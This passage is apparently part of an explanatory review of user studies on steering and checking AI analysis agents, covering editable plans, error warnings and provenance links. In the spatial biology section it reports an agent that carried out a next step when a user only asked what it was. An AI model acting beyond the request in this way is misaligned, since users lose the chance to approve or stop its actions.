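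Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock later measured the effect of novelty in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026). They had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically and differed only in appearance and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. The label also modestly affected how many errors participants made. For example, they missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

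Kazemitabaar et al. also found higher ratings without a clear gain in performance, so novelty could account for some of the increase in felt control, but it is less likely to account for all of it. A general liking for new software should also have raised the ratings for ease of steering and sense of success, and it would not explain why participants found Phasewise more overwhelming than the chat. Participants also gave specific reasons for feeling in control, such as being able to edit a few lines at a time. Kazemitabaar et al. describe these reports as perceptions and leave measuring actual control to future work.

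### Was Stepwise the most effective?

In their summary of the results, Kazemitabaar and colleagues call Stepwise "the most balanced and effective of the three" interfaces because participants preferred both new interfaces to the chat, but Phasewise overloaded them with information. The July preprint had the same counts of hints and failures but did not include this verdict.

"Balanced" is a fair description of Stepwise's ratings. Users felt better able to control, correct and verify the AI's work with Stepwise than with the chat, without feeling significantly more overwhelmed. The evidence that Stepwise was less overwhelming than Phasewise is indirect. Users found Phasewise significantly more overwhelming than the chat, while Stepwise did not differ significantly from the chat. That does not establish a difference between Phasewise and Stepwise, and the paper reports no significant result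 for that comparison.

Calling Stepwise "effective" is harder to defend. Its users needed the fewest hints but left the most tasks unfinished, and hints and unfinished tasks add up to the same total for Stepwise and Phasewise. One participant, P13, failed to finish three tasks, and up to two of those could be among the four left unfinished with Stepwise, so the higher failure count is weak evidence against it. The lower hint count is equally weak evidence in its favour. A designer could reasonably choose Stepwise for users who feel overloaded by Phasewise, but this experiment gives no firm reason to expect those users to catch more errors with it.

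## What later experiments found about control and results

Every participant in the 2024 study started from a wrong answer, so the experiment showed only how people repair bad work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also tested what people do to good work. Its 248 participants, recruited online, handled six everyday tasks with an AI agent, a program in which an LLM acts by calling other software. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4 Turbo used in the 2024 study, and its actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

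The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 participants. The first could edit the plan; the second could approve, correct or replace each action; the third could do both; and the fourth could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was right. They scored the plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether the agent's actions produced the right result.

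### Editing good plans and bad ones

| Task | AI's plan | Plan in groups that could edit it | Correct: no control | Correct: plan only | Correct: actions only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Card repayment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
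| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved only the currency exchange plan. The task required two transactions, but the AI had put both into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Splitting the step solved the problem, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but only 10 to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result.

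Four of the other five plans became significantly worse, including the flawed plan for the TV repair. Some decline among the good plans is unsurprising, because a perfect plan's score can only fall. But for the alarm, the results got worse too. Between 89 and 95% of participants got the right alarms when they had to accept the AI's plan, compared with 75 to 82% when they could edit it.

Control over the agent's actions helped most in the task about a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who saw each action before it ran got the right result 22 to 23% of the time, compared with 3 to 6% for the others. Across all six tasks, average accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups.

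He et al. also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. In the groups that could not edit, only 3 to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task. People who could edit were no better at telling good plans from bad. They were significantly less confident in the plans than people who left everything to the agent, but this would have helped only if they had lost confidence mainly in the flawed plans.

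The experiment did not measure how much control participants felt, and its tasks differ from data analysis. Some of the trouble came from the rule of one action per step, which Stepwise and Phasewise do not have. Participants also could not return to the plan after the agent began to act, whereas Stepwise users can go back to an earlier assumption.

### Clearer steps for people who do not program

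Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied data analysis, but with business users who had no professional experience of programming or data science. Ten people, mostly in marketing and sales, judged an AI's answers to eight questions about a fictional TV company's sales. They saw a plain-language account of the method and results, but not the code. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

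A second survey, with 18 new participants, used new AI answers divided into clearly marked steps. For half the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives, such as another way to measure a model's error.

One question asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of 10 people noticed this in the plain text, 8 of 9 when the steps were separate, and 4 of 9 when the alternatives appeared as well. The groups are too small to show whether the format made a difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about .14 for 8 of 9 against 5 of 10.

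This was also the only flaw for which separate steps alone made a substantial difference. On four tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three others, they found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical.

Participants noticed faulty logic more often than missing elements. Most did not notice that the AI had explained peaks in sales without considering the season, though someone in marketing could be expected to think of it. When the AI had to add variables that might predict sales, nobody named one that it had left out. The missing remote-work condition in the 2024 salary task is also an error of omission.

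Virk and Liu let their participants read and criticise the steps but not edit them, so the surveys tested how an interface presents the steps, not the effect of controlling them. Participants in the 2024 study were programmers and could also check the code.

### Better writing with less felt control

Results and participants' sense of control moved in opposite directions in a much larger experiment on writing. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 US workers each write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. Advait Sarkar co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 study.

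Everyone had a chat and an editable document. For the first brief, about half also had two panels that appeared before the AI wrote a draft. The first panel had questions about the writer's goal, including the message, the reader and the desired outcome. The second offered choices of approach and structure that the AI generated for that task. This order resembles Phasewise's.

| First brief | With panels | Without panels |
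|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 27.8 min | 16.4 min |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Quality | higher by 0.29 standard deviations | |
| Felt control (1 to 5) | lower by 0.25 points | |
| AI's helpfulness (1 to 5) | lower by 0.34 points | |

The researchers removed headings and other formatting from the briefs, and an LLM, GPT-5.4, then scored them on seven criteria. On a sample of 107 briefs, its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The human raters saw a larger advantage for the panels, but they read the briefs with the formatting intact, and the briefs written with panels had more headings. The advantage was smaller (0.21 standard deviations) but still present in the second brief, which everyone wrote without panels and in about the same time.

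The drop in how much control people felt is less certain than the drop in helpfulness. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.49 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. Still, these results give no evidence that the panels improved the writing by making people feel more in control.

Different baselines may explain why felt control rose in 2024 and fell here. The 2024 chat did not let users edit its code or assumptions, so Stepwise and Phasewise gave them an ability the chat lacked. Kewenig and colleagues let both groups edit the document directly, and the panels mainly added decisions to make before a draft appeared. If so, the feeling of control in 2024 came more from being able to edit the AI's work than from having that work divided into parts. The rating procedures also differed. The 2024 participants used all three interfaces and could compare them, while each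 writer here had used only one when rating it.

Writing quality is also a different outcome from error detection, since a clear and persuasive brief can still contain a wrong figure. The experiment shows that a tool can improve work while making users feel less in control. Because its open-ended tasks had no known errors for participants to find, it does not show that editing assumptions helps an analyst catch a missing filter.

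In their review of earlier research, Kewenig and colleagues cite the 2024 study as finding that both editable interfaces "facilitated steering and verification". The verification finding is based on participants' ratings of how easy it was, because the number of hints they needed did not differ significantly. Kewenig and colleagues' own results are a good reason to keep opinion and performance separate, and they recommend that studies of AI tools measure both.

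### Following an agent that keeps working

Stepwise and Phasewise stop and wait for the user. Many newer agents run a long series of operations without stopping, and the user has to work out what they are doing before deciding whether it is right.

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten researchers use Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientific analysis. Spatial biologists study where cells and molecules lie in a tissue. Each participant worked on their own images for about an hour. The participants sent 100 prompts in total, the agent replied with 1,180 messages, and a built-in AI reviewer added 400 more.

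Eight of the ten participants had trouble following the agent's work. One had received a finished image four minutes earlier, couldn't tell why the agent was still running, and decided to stop it. Another asked what the next step was, and the agent carried it out. An interface with fixed intervention points would have let the participant ask about the next step without giving the agent permission to take it.

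The biologists wanted to check results against the tissue. All ten said that a full explanation and the code would not be enough to make them trust a result they could not see. The agent produced only static pictures in these sessions, so four participants opened the data in napari, an image viewer where they could zoom and switch markers on and off. One of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt to open the viewer. Another suspected an error, compared the result with the raw image and concluded that the agent was right.

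These participants knew their data far better than the 2024 analysts, who relied on the experimenter's explanation of each table. One noticed that the image channels were in the wrong order and corrected it. But participants could also use their expertise to explain away an error. One participant attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, when the actual cause was the agent's unsuitable method for drawing cell boundaries. Hugie and colleagues did not audit the finished analyses, so the number of errors left in them is unknown.

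An agent's work is even harder to follow when the agent pursues several questions at once. AdaLens, a system by Liu and colleagues, shows each line of inquiry on a timeline, along with the data columns it used. The analyst can select a finding or a column and tell the agent to focus on it, ignore it or explore it further. In the salary task, a display like this might show that no line of inquiry had used the remote-work column, but the analyst would still have to know that the column mattered. Users gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. That is a high score for ease of use, but the questionnaire does not measure how many errors people catch.

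### Pointing users to possible errors

Another approach is to have software look for problems and direct the user to them. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of following agents that cleaned data and built prediction models. Fifteen people each did two tasks. Five saw the agent's raw record of its work, and five saw summaries at several levels of detail, with warnings about suspicious steps. The other five used MUSE, which also had summaries and warnings but let users question or revise a step on the spot.

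Participants succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks with the raw record and on 9 of 10 with each of the two kinds of summary. In all seven failures, participants used the full 30 minutes allowed, so the summaries may have helped mainly by making people faster. The success rates are therefore weak evidence that the summaries helped people catch more mistakes.

The mean confidence ratings were 4.20, 2.60 and 5.80, apparently for the raw record, the simpler summaries and MUSE in that order. If so, people with the simpler summaries felt less sure of their results than those with the raw record, even though they succeeded far more often. With five people in each group, one or two unusually cautious participants could account for much of the difference in confidence.

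MUSE users fixed an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 for people who saw warnings but had to make the fixes elsewhere. They acted most readily on warnings about method with an obvious fix, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. Warnings about the meaning of the data led to only two revisions and one question, even though unchecked assumptions about the table's structure made up 56% of all warnings. Most errors in the 2024 tasks also concerned the meaning of the data, and people can't judge those errors without knowing what the columns mean.

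Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a more direct kind of help, a system that links each figure in a chatbot's answer to the steps that produced it. The user points at a figure and sees, for example, which website visits the AI selected and what it counted. In one experiment, 90 people rated ten statements about an online shop, four of which were wrong. A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the code, and a third saw the linked steps.

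| Mean rating, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate) | Statement only | Code | Linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Two of the errors closely resemble the missing condition in the salary task. In one, the AI reported where visitors aged 45 to 70 came from, but the calculation included visitors of all ages. People who saw the code rated wrong statements near the middle of the scale on average, so seeing the code made them doubt the statements but not firmly reject them.

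The linked steps appear to have worked much better, but the interface had already marked the wrong figures and conflicting results in red. The experiment therefore shows that people accept accurate warnings when they can see the evidence, but it does not show how well they would find errors without the marks. The researchers prepared the marks themselves, whereas in ordinary use a second AI agent would have to find the errors, and it could miss some or flag correct figures.

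Participants who saw the linked steps also rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than those who saw the code (0.77 against 1.80 on the same range). The first group had just seen clear proof that four of the chatbot's ten statements were wrong. A lower rating of the AI can be a sign that a tool meant to expose mistakes is working.

### When most first answers are right

As models improve, users will more often check answers that are already correct, so the harm that edits can do will matter more.

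A simple calculation shows why. Let w be the share of the AI's results that are wrong, f the share of wrong results that users put right, and h the share of right results that users spoil. Editing increases the number of correct results only if

w × f > (1 − w) × h, or equivalently w > h / (f + h).

In the 2024 experiment the AI was always wrong (w = 1), so there were no correct answers for users to spoil. Results from He et al. give rough estimates for an AI that is sometimes right. People who could edit only the plan corrected about 10% of the currency exchanges. On the flights task, accuracy was 92% in that group and 98% in the group with no control, which suggests that editing spoiled about 6% of correct answers (h), although the difference was not significant. With these values, editing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 38% of the time. Using the alarm task's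 larger drop, from 95% to 75%, raises the threshold to about 68%.

Skilled users should do better, because the analysts in the 2024 study fixed about 85% of the errors in their completed tasks without a hint. If they also made 6% of correct answers wrong, their edits would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong more than about 7% of the time. But the analysts knew they were looking for mistakes, and people who rarely see mistakes would probably check less carefully.

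Users also need some idea of how often the AI is wrong so they can decide how much to check. In the MUSE experiment, agents running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered 27% more warnings than those running on Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that participants could reliably tell which model they were using.
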